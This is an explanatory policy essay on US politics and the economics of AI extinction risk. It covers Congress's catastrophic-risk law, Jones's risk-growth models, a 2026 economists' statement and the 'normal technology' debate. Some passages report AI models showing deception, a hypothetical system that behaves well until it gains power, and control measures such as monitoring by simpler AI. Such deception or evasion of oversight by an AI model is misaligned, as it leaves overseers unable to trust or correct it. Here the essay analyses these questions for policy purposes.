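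Clark says he isn't excusing policymakers, but he helps to run a company these policies would regulate, and his essay is an imagined scene without data. Other evidence supports his point about feedback. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 experts for the research organisation RAND because it was still uncertain how well any of the proposed measures would work. The problem may be less severe than Clark suggests, because even though a government can't observe an averted extinction, it can check whether a company's security keeps out hired hackers, or whether a model in a test lets people switch it off. Officials could be judged on results like these if enough people agreed that those results mattered.

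### When Congress acted early

Congress sometimes does prepare for a disaster that hasn't happened. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but in 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find and track, by 2020, at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across. The risk from asteroids is far smaller than most published estimates of the risk from AI. Chevalier gives the yearly odds as about 1 in 20,000 for an impact that causes mass casualties in one area and 1 in 700,000 for one that might end civilisation.

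After passing the law, Congress at first left the survey largely unfunded, and serious work on deflecting asteroids began only in 2015. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier roughly estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence between 2015 and 2024.

She calculated the value of a life implied by this spending. If the programme halves the risk, it saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years. At a generous estimate of $3 billion in total costs, that is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she uses. The $0.75 million figure is too low because she treats a city-sized impact anywhere in the country as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Counting only impacts that might end civilisation raises it to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark. Europe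 spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

Asteroid defence has several advantages that AI policy lacks. Astronomers agree about orbits and can calculate them years ahead. No company makes money from asteroids, so no industry lobbies against stopping them, while NASA and its contractors benefit from the budget. The results are easy to measure, because NASA can count the objects it has found and time the orbit of the one it hit. The programme is also popular. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought the agency shouldn't do it. If spending on asteroid defence is still low despite these advantages, funding for AI safety is likely to be harder to get. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up planetary defence spending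 in their 2026 budgets while cutting AI risk spending.

Low spending doesn't prove that politicians' incentives are to blame. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 dealt with AI more directly. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in the Senate five months before ChatGPT's release. The report accompanying the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), listed the abuse of AI as a potential emerging risk, along with pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The committee approved the bill by voice vote. By October the text was part of a much larger amendment that also covered economic security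 and transnational crime (Congressional Record, 2022), and it became law that December as part of the annual defence bill.

American law defined existential risk before most members of Congress had heard of the idea. The definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The act lists "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies among the dangers to assess. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to consult more than a dozen other departments and agencies and send Congress an assessment, with expert estimates of the total risk, within a year and then every ten years.

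The department gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. The resulting assessment, RAND (2024), covered AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and concluded that the overall risk had been growing. It came out in October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the first report to Congress. Such an assessment can lower concern as well as raise it. For example, a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, pointed out that RAND did not identify climate change as an existential risk. The next report, with any update on AI, isn't due until 2033.

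The act was easy to support because it cost almost nobody anything. The Senate committee found that it would have no regulatory impact, and the Congressional Budget Office found that it would involve no direct spending and place no new duties on companies. Members didn't have to agree on which danger was the most serious, since the act covered all of them, and few would vote against a defence bill because it required a report on such dangers. The theory allows for early action of this kind. A better test would be a case in which Congress imposed large costs on a powerful industry to prevent something that had never happened. Neither the asteroid survey nor the 2022 act imposed such costs.

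### Perhaps officials think the risk is small

Many officials may not believe in the danger, and the explanations above apply only to those who do. The LessWrong survey found only about twenty members of Congress who took AGI seriously, so there is no sign that most of the others believe in the danger. Looking back in 2026, Amodei writes that AI resembled a consumer app or cryptocurrency to anyone who considered only what it could do at the time, and that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do anything but leave it alone.

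Elected officials had reasons to doubt the risk from AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges governments to guard against extinction by AI, but they accept that scientists have reached no consensus on how likely it is. They also note that most of the experts who warn of it don't claim that the probability is high. Their argument relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. An official who doubts the risk can reply that governments don't have enough money to take precautions against every conceivable catastrophe.

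If electoral incentives were the main obstacle, members of Congress who believed in the danger would mostly keep quiet, and those about to retire would be bolder. A little evidence supports the second prediction. Portman was retiring when he introduced the 2022 act, and so was Romney when he proposed safeguards for the largest models in 2024. But Angus King backed Romney's proposal in a year when he was up for re-election. And several members who have described the danger publicly, such as Krishnamoorthi, Hawley and Blumenthal, went on to propose legislation about it. That suggests belief matters a good deal, at least for proposing a bill, which is much easier than getting one passed.

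The two explanations are also hard to separate, because incentives affect what officials learn. Studying AI takes time and wins few votes, so a busy member may never look closely enough to form a considered view of the risk, and may go on assuming it is small. The economist Anthony Downs made a similar argument about voters in 1957, saying that it is rational for most people not to study the issues because one vote almost never decides an election.

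How much this matters depends on how large the risk is. If the ten-year risk in the invented example were one in a million instead of 1%, the bill would save 34 Americans in expectation instead of 340,000. At a cost of $10 billion, and with each American life valued at $7.5 million as in Chevalier's comparison, the bill would be worth passing only if the risk were above about 1 in 25,000. A member who had studied the subject and sincerely believed the risk was lower would be right to vote no, whatever the voters thought.

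## How do economists frame AI, and where does extinction enter their models?

Most economists study AI as they would any other labor-saving machine, asking how much it will increase output, what will happen to wages and which workers will lose their jobs. A few have asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth, or how much a government should spend to reduce that risk. The government's economists have mostly written about growth, jobs and the budget.

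### AI as a cheaper way to do tasks

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A paralegal, for example, searches old cases, drafts letters and talks to clients. If AI can search the cases more cheaply, the law firm gives it that task and the paralegal has more time for the others. The firm may then need fewer paralegals, or it may need more if cheaper legal help brings in enough new clients.

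Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, applied this approach to the whole American economy. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, uses a version of Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, when a task gets cheaper, productivity (what the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by the task's share of GDP multiplied by the fraction of its cost saved. For example, if trucking makes up 2% of GDP and its costs fall by a tenth, the country can produce about 0.2% more with the same workers and machines.

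Acemoglu therefore needed to know how many tasks AI would take on and how much it would save on each. Other researchers' ratings suggested that AI could do or help with tasks making up 19.9% of the economy. A study of computer vision suggested that businesses would find it profitable to automate about 23% of such tasks, and Acemoglu used that figure for the next ten years, which left 4.6% of the economy. In experiments, AI had cut the labour cost of tasks such as business writing and customer support by about 27% on average. Labour is only a little over half of what these tasks cost, so the overall saving was about 14.4%. The gain in productivity was then:

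0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered the estimate to about 0.53% because the experiments had used fairly easy tasks with clear right answers, and he expected AI to save less on harder ones, such as diagnosing an unusual illness.

This forecast relied on experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier, and it was at the low end. Goldman Sachs had suggested in 2023 that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, and in September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group that congressional staff often consult, put the gain for the United States at 1.5% by 2035. The economics writer Noah Smith complains that Acemoglu got a small number by arbitrarily ignoring parts of his own model. The most obvious omission is faster research. AI that speeds up invention could raise growth year after year, which a one-time saving on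 existing tasks does not capture.

In July 2026 Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that the acceleration in AI's abilities around the start of the year had surprised him, and that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. That is more than double the 4.6% in his paper. With the same saving per task, the formula gives a productivity gain of about 1.4%, which is still small. He still described Dario Amodei's forecast, that AI agents would take over 40% or 50% of entry-level positions within a couple of years, as unrealistic.

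Other economists are also divided on how AI will affect the number of jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected no net effect, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

### Why the task model cannot include extinction

In Acemoglu's formula, AI changes the economy by making some tasks cheaper. The formula applies only if there are still workers to do the other tasks and customers to buy the results. Elsewhere in the paper, Acemoglu pointed out that AI could create products, such as manipulative social media, that raise GDP while making people worse off. But neither the share of tasks affected nor the cost savings can represent everyone's death. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of extinction by 2030 could enter the same numbers as someone who thought there was none, and get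 the same forecast.

That is reasonable in a model meant to forecast productivity, but it becomes misleading if an official reads a small productivity gain as evidence that AI is too weak to be dangerous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones explains how AI could be dangerous while adding little to productivity. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can do some calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide what to calculate, so the large economic gains come only after AI has taken over most of the weak links. Breaking just one link, however, can be enough to cause harm. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP and still let someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

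### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones has also done more than any other economist to put extinction into a standard model. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes people richer but carries some chance that the AI kills everyone. Jones asks when society should switch it off.

The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. American regulators value an average person's life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

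Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual rate, and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. (Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up".) If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, the 1% risk from running the AI for another year is an expected loss of 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should keep running it. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss is then 10% as well.

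How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to somebody who already consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The results are very different:

- With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer. By then there is a one-in-three chance that it has killed everyone.
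- With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss starts at 12%. That is more than the gain, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever value of γ is right.

The model also implies that rich people and rich countries should accept less risk than poor ones, because they have more to lose and gain less from faster growth.

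Jones then built a second version in which society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. In this version, we can work out by hand how much risk unlimited wealth would justify. If γ is 2, and a year of being dead scores 0 and a year of present-day American life scores 6, extra consumption loses its value so fast that a year of unlimited wealth scores only 7. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half of it for the ordinary risk of dying, so unlimited wealth starting today is worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. Life without the AI, with consumption growing at its usual 2% a year, is worth 325, because ordinary growth also gradually brings people closer to 7. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival is 325 ÷ 350, or about 93%, so society should refuse unlimited wealth if the risk of extinction is above about 7%.

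Now suppose the AI would also halve the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100. The discount rate falls to 1.5%, and success is worth 7 ÷ 0.015, or about 467. The gamble now breaks even at a 30% risk of extinction.

The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in each case that Jones considered.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, lives twice as long |
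|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years, unlike extra money, do not lose value as people get more of them. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI cannot lengthen lives, since there is more to lose. But if AI can double lifespans, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk, to more than 90% in one of Jones's calculations, because those future people would live longer too.

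Many people would reject that conclusion, and Jones doesn't offer it as advice. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the individual deaths should accept less risk than the table suggests. The model also allows only two choices, to use the AI or not, but Jones notes that it may be better to wait while researchers make it safer. That is closer to the decision Congress would face, since most proposed laws would make developers test or secure their models, and few would ban advanced AI forever.

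### How much should a government spend?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks what society should pay to make it safer. The paper uses the same $10 million value of life. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the country produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Spread over ten or twenty years, that would be 5% to 10% of income annually, if the money could remove the whole risk. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Its 1% risk is also lower than the median estimate in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, which was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

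Money probably can't remove the whole risk, so Jones had to assume how much spending would reduce it. In his main example, the risk is 1% over the next decade, and half of it is unavoidable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it, and at least 1% in about two-thirds. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease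 that killed about 0.3% of those infected, though he admits that 4% may not have been the right amount.

The percentages in the main example look much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The mismatch seems to arise because the model compares ten years of spending with the loss of only one year's consumption. If that were corrected and nothing else changed, even the first dollar of spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above roughly 2.5%. The example uses a risk of 1%, though many of the researchers in the survey gave figures above 2.5%.

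The case for spending more than governments do now can still hold after this correction, because it depends mostly on what the first few billion dollars would buy. If each life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme would pay for itself in American lives alone by lowering the chance of extinction by about three in a million. Jones assumed that spending an entire year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk. That may be far too pessimistic about cheap measures, such as better security at AI laboratories, or too optimistic if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence at any price. Neither Jones nor anyone else has had the evidence to settle this.

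Such calculations can be relevant even to officials who don't care about the distant future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley wrote their chapter, *Longtermism's Limited Role*, partly to make this point to longtermists, who think that the welfare of future generations should matter greatly to decisions made now. They argue that longtermism taken literally would justify reducing existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, which a democratic government could not accept. They also argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

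### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signers ranged from Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz on the left to Tyler Cowen on the free-market right. They also included former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, *Fortune*, 2026). Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed.

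Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed the full text, which is four sentences long. The signers expect that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and think this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people and benefiting society.

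They name only one risk, large-scale job displacement. They don't mention extinction, loss of control or weapons, and don't propose any policy. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, by contrast, was about extinction and didn't mention jobs.

The organisers almost certainly knew about the more extreme dangers. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But their subject was the economy, and they wanted signatures from people who disagree about almost everything else. Axios said they won broad support by keeping the text "tight and vague". Acemoglu has said that he couldn't have signed the original version and that he helped revise it. He especially liked the ending, about steering AI to complement people, because he sees the pursuit of AGI as a plan to push people out of meaningful work.

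Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement but told Guggenheim it was too weak because it gave the government no principle to follow. The principle he wanted concerned jobs rather than survival, namely that companies should design AI to help workers, not to replace them.

Noah Smith refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason. He explained in his Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that people would associate the signers with whatever policies the organisers later proposed. He also thinks steering is impossible, since inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, once predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but hospitals went on to hire more. Employment among Americans in their early twenties was about the same in July 2026 as before ChatGPT's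 release, so Smith thought doing nothing about the economic effects might be best.

### From economists to officials

Congress has its own economists at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a non-partisan agency that forecasts the federal budget and estimates what bills would cost. In keeping with that role, the CBO's December 2024 report on AI's potential effects discussed economic growth, employment, wages and the distribution of income, and then how changes in these might affect tax revenue and federal spending.

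The CBO's cost estimates probably matter more than its reports, because members see one for nearly every bill a committee approves. An estimate covers what the bill would cost the Treasury and whether it would impose large costs on companies or on state and local governments. It doesn't put a value on any lives the bill might save. The invented bill that cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save American lives worth $3.4 trillion, at $10 million each. If it also set aside $1 billion to test frontier models, the CBO's estimate would include only the $1 billion.

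Federal agencies put a dollar value on lives when they write regulations, which is where the $10 million figure comes from. A regulator could in principle use Jones's method to justify a rule on frontier models, but Congress has given no agency the power to block a dangerous model.

The president's economists have kept to much the same questions. The Council of Economic Advisers, a small group in the White House, wrote a chapter on AI for the *Economic Report of the President* in March 2024, under President Biden. It used the task approach to consider which workers AI might replace or help. In a January 2026 paper, under President Trump, the Council compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and asked whether some countries would pull ahead of others.

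Economists also speak to officials directly. Acemoglu testified in November 2023 to the Senate Homeland Security committee, which a year earlier had produced the law requiring an assessment of existential risks. He made his usual case for redirecting AI to help workers. Jones discussed catastrophic risk in a talk to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth*, introducing it as "a topic that we talk less about".

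The day after economists released their statement, the House Democrats' commission on AI held a private session for members. A senior aide told Guggenheim that the three big subjects were jobs, energy and child safety. Ted Lieu, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, co-chairs the commission. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had recently issued an executive order on AI. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said on a Cato Institute podcast that the order was "entirely concerned" with the labour market.

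Economists are only partly responsible for this. Constituents already worry about their jobs and electricity bills, so politicians would have good reason to discuss those subjects even if no economist had ever studied AI. Economists add numbers and an official process that uses them. A member of Congress can get an answer from the CBO about how AI will affect tax revenue, but no office in Congress routinely estimates how a bill would change the risk of extinction.

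### Why most economists leave extinction out

Some economists have noticed the gap. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and former economics professor, chose the risk that "the system does not merely falter, but ends" as the subject of a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, and said that economists had largely neglected it. The film-maker and investor Charles Ferguson is harsher. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, accuses economists of "tunnel vision", because they expect markets to adjust smoothly and so dismiss extreme outcomes, good or bad. He reminds readers that leading economists also said deregulation couldn't cause a financial crisis. (He owns shares in many AI companies, so he stands to gain if people believe that the technology is powerful.)

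Economists have good reason to be cautious about forecasts of drastic change from AI. They learn mostly from precedent, and the precedents are reassuring. Cochrane points out that long-run American growth has stayed between about 2% and 3.5% a year as every major technology arrived, and that the farmers whom tractors replaced found other work. On this evidence, 10% growth and mass unemployment look unlikely, and extinction looks even less likely. But a record of technologies that people controlled is weak evidence about one that might escape control, because the record would be the same whether the danger from superintelligence was large or nonexistent.

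The lack of data is a more serious difficulty. Cochrane calls his own profession "terrible at understanding completely new technologies" and has a low opinion of its attempts to forecast the cost of climate change a century ahead. An economist who shares that view could reasonably refuse to publish a number for the risk of extinction. But leaving extinction out of a forecast has the same effect as setting the risk to zero, which is also a guess. Invented numbers can also help show which facts matter most. In Jones's model with γ at 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. That is a strong reason to fund research on the size of the risk.

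Cochrane would rather have governments deal with problems as they appear. Early aeroplanes were dangerous, and people made them safer by fixing one fault after another, without a regulator directing the design. He fears that regulating too early will stifle useful inventions, as he thinks it did with nuclear power, or that officials who must approve AI models will use that power to censor them. These dangers are real, but Cochrane was arguing mainly about jobs, where mistakes are usually reversible. Wiener's objection to waiting still applies to extinction, since the first mistake could be fatal.

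Other economists think the danger is real but is somebody else's job to address. Smith refused to sign, but wrote in the same post that AI presents "a very severe security threat" and that governments must act on it. He didn't think this threat justified intervening in the labour market. This division of work is sensible, provided the security experts' conclusions reach the people who decide economic policy.

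Cochrane also complained that nobody calling for regulation had identified a market failure, a reason why companies pursuing their own interests would harm society. He may be right about jobs, but extinction risk is an obvious candidate for a market failure. A developer that takes a 1% risk of killing everyone keeps the profits if things go well, while eight billion people share the risk and have no say in it. Jones describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if they all slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone. A company may even justify staying in the race on the grounds that it is more careful than its rivals. Jones has suggested taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

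Other economists have begun to model this race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that once the market is large enough, companies in their model race to build AGI even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments to go slowly, and a cautious government project could each help in some circumstances but not others.

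## What policies follow if AI is treated as an ordinary technology?

Economists who expect modest gains from AI often point out that businesses take years to reorganise around a new tool. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the same observation and draw conclusions about safety and government policy. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

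### Three claims in one

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend that people treat it as one. Someone could accept the description but doubt the prediction. Following the recommendation would also make the prediction more likely to come true, because a society that insists on supervising its AI systems is more likely to stay in control of them.

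The prediction depends on separating the stages by which a technology changes the world. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that drafts contracts. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider process in which industries rearrange their work around it. Invention can be sudden, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. The gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and retrained their workers.

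Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, while the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

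The essay's case against loss of control is separate from its case about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. They see AI as another such tool, so they doubt that it will ever far outdo people who use AI themselves, except at tasks like chess where speed of calculation decides the result. They made two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

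If that is right, controlling AI is mostly familiar engineering. A company can give a system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, stop it automatically when it behaves oddly, and use simpler, more reliable AI to monitor more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of people's work.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. More observation will not settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade, because that depends on how events unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment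 is like the asteroid case because the argument for it rests on assumptions about AI that researchers can test, and they think some of these are dubious. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws and tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

A more deceptive system might behave well only until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch deception.

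### Resilience or nonproliferation

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose resilience and reject nonproliferation. Nonproliferation policies limit who can build or hold a dangerous technology. For AI, they include licences for developers, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience policies make society better able to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source.

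Their simplest example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a salesman or a thief. If the developer makes the model refuse, the salesman loses a useful tool while the thief switches to another model. Email filters and browser warnings work better, and they also work against emails written by people. Similarly, governments can guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI.

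Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation for long. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so inspectors would have to watch more and more computers. They also think nonproliferation would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. A licence that only a few companies could get would make those companies richer and more powerful. If thousands of products relied on the same model, one flaw would expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Defenders would lose tools that determined attackers could still build, and only the licensed companies' own researchers could study the most advanced models closely.

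They also argue from political philosophy that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They reject attempts to settle the matter with probabilities, a position that would rule out calculations like those of the economist Charles Jones. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but nobody has a set of similar past cases for extinction by AI, or a precise model of it, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

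Yet the choice between the two policies depends on which future is more likely. Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help in any future, such as warning systems, more technical expertise in government and better research on risks. They admit that others, including the release of open models to increase competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. An official who follows their advice is still implicitly betting that superintelligence isn't close.

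In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI and jobs but not their account of its risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee, which justifies "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking. By this test, a licensing law that Congress debated and passed would be less extraordinary than the same rule imposed by emergency order, though it would still need a strong justification.

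Their examples come from earlier scares about computers. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, in its first draft, would have banned distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

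Automated tools for finding software flaws are a closer parallel to today's models. For years, anyone has been able to download these tools, which search code on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited most, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The change still caused disruption, and Narayanan and Kapoor recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The parallel is good for misuse but weaker for loss of control, because none of those tools pursued goals of its own.

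### Which policies each view favours

The same fact can support opposite policies. Suppose a company builds a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If AI is a normal technology, the urgent job is to get the model to hospitals and power companies so they can repair their systems before criminals attack. If the model is a step towards superintelligence, the urgent job is to protect it from theft and find out whether it can help build its successor.

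| Measure | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence may come soon | Do both sides accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of developers | Harmful: it entrenches large companies, and bad actors can ignore it | Attractive: a government can watch a few developers more closely | No |
| Government approval before release | Harmful if compulsory, though voluntary tests give defenders time to prepare | Useful, but too late if the danger arises inside the laboratory | Testing yes, a government veto no |
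| A pause in development | Harmful: it delays benefits and defensive tools | Worth seeking, especially if the United States and China both slow down | No |
| Incident reporting | Useful: it shows what goes wrong in practice | Useful: it may reveal early signs of loss of control | **Yes** |
| Whistleblower protection | Useful: it brings out evidence that companies might hide | Useful: staff may be the only people who know about a secret leap in ability | **Yes** |
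| Defensive cybersecurity | Central to the whole approach | Useful at first, but inadequate against a superintelligence | **Yes** |
| Liability for harm | Useful within limits: causes are hard to prove, and the threat of lawsuits may deter good products | Useful for smaller accidents, worthless after extinction | In part |

The objections to licensing are even stronger against a pause, which would stop careful developers as well as careless ones. Liability cannot deter companies from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue them. Wiener calls this problem underdeterrence.

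The two camps also disagree about research funding, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it an area where compromise is healthy. They say safety research focuses too much on what models could do and too little on how criminals actually use them. Their critics reply that the imbalance runs the other way. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI, which covers subjects such as bias and privacy, while the critics' rough estimate of the number of alignment researchers at all companies worldwide was 125.

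### The AI Futures Project's reply

Those critics are the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Two weeks before the essay appeared, the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its response to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), disputes six of the essay's theses. The group says all six disputes stem from its main disagreement. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which most of the essay's assumptions about what AI cannot do would no longer hold.

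**Advanced AI will spread slowly.** The group replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, without waiting for their hospitals to buy it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and millions of people kept using it. The most important users in the group's scenario are the AI companies, which can apply their own models to research without anyone's permission. This is the strongest point in the reply, because hospitals' caution doesn't slow research inside AI companies.

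Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outside world limits the speed of progress. The group replies that self-driving software needed decades of practice, while teenagers learn to drive in months. It concludes that the software learned inefficiently from its data, a fault that better AI could overcome. A reader commenting on the reply fairly objects that human learners may start with circuits for balance and movement that took evolution a very long time to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected any automation of AI research to be gradual. The group agrees, but points out that gradual change can still be dangerously fast.

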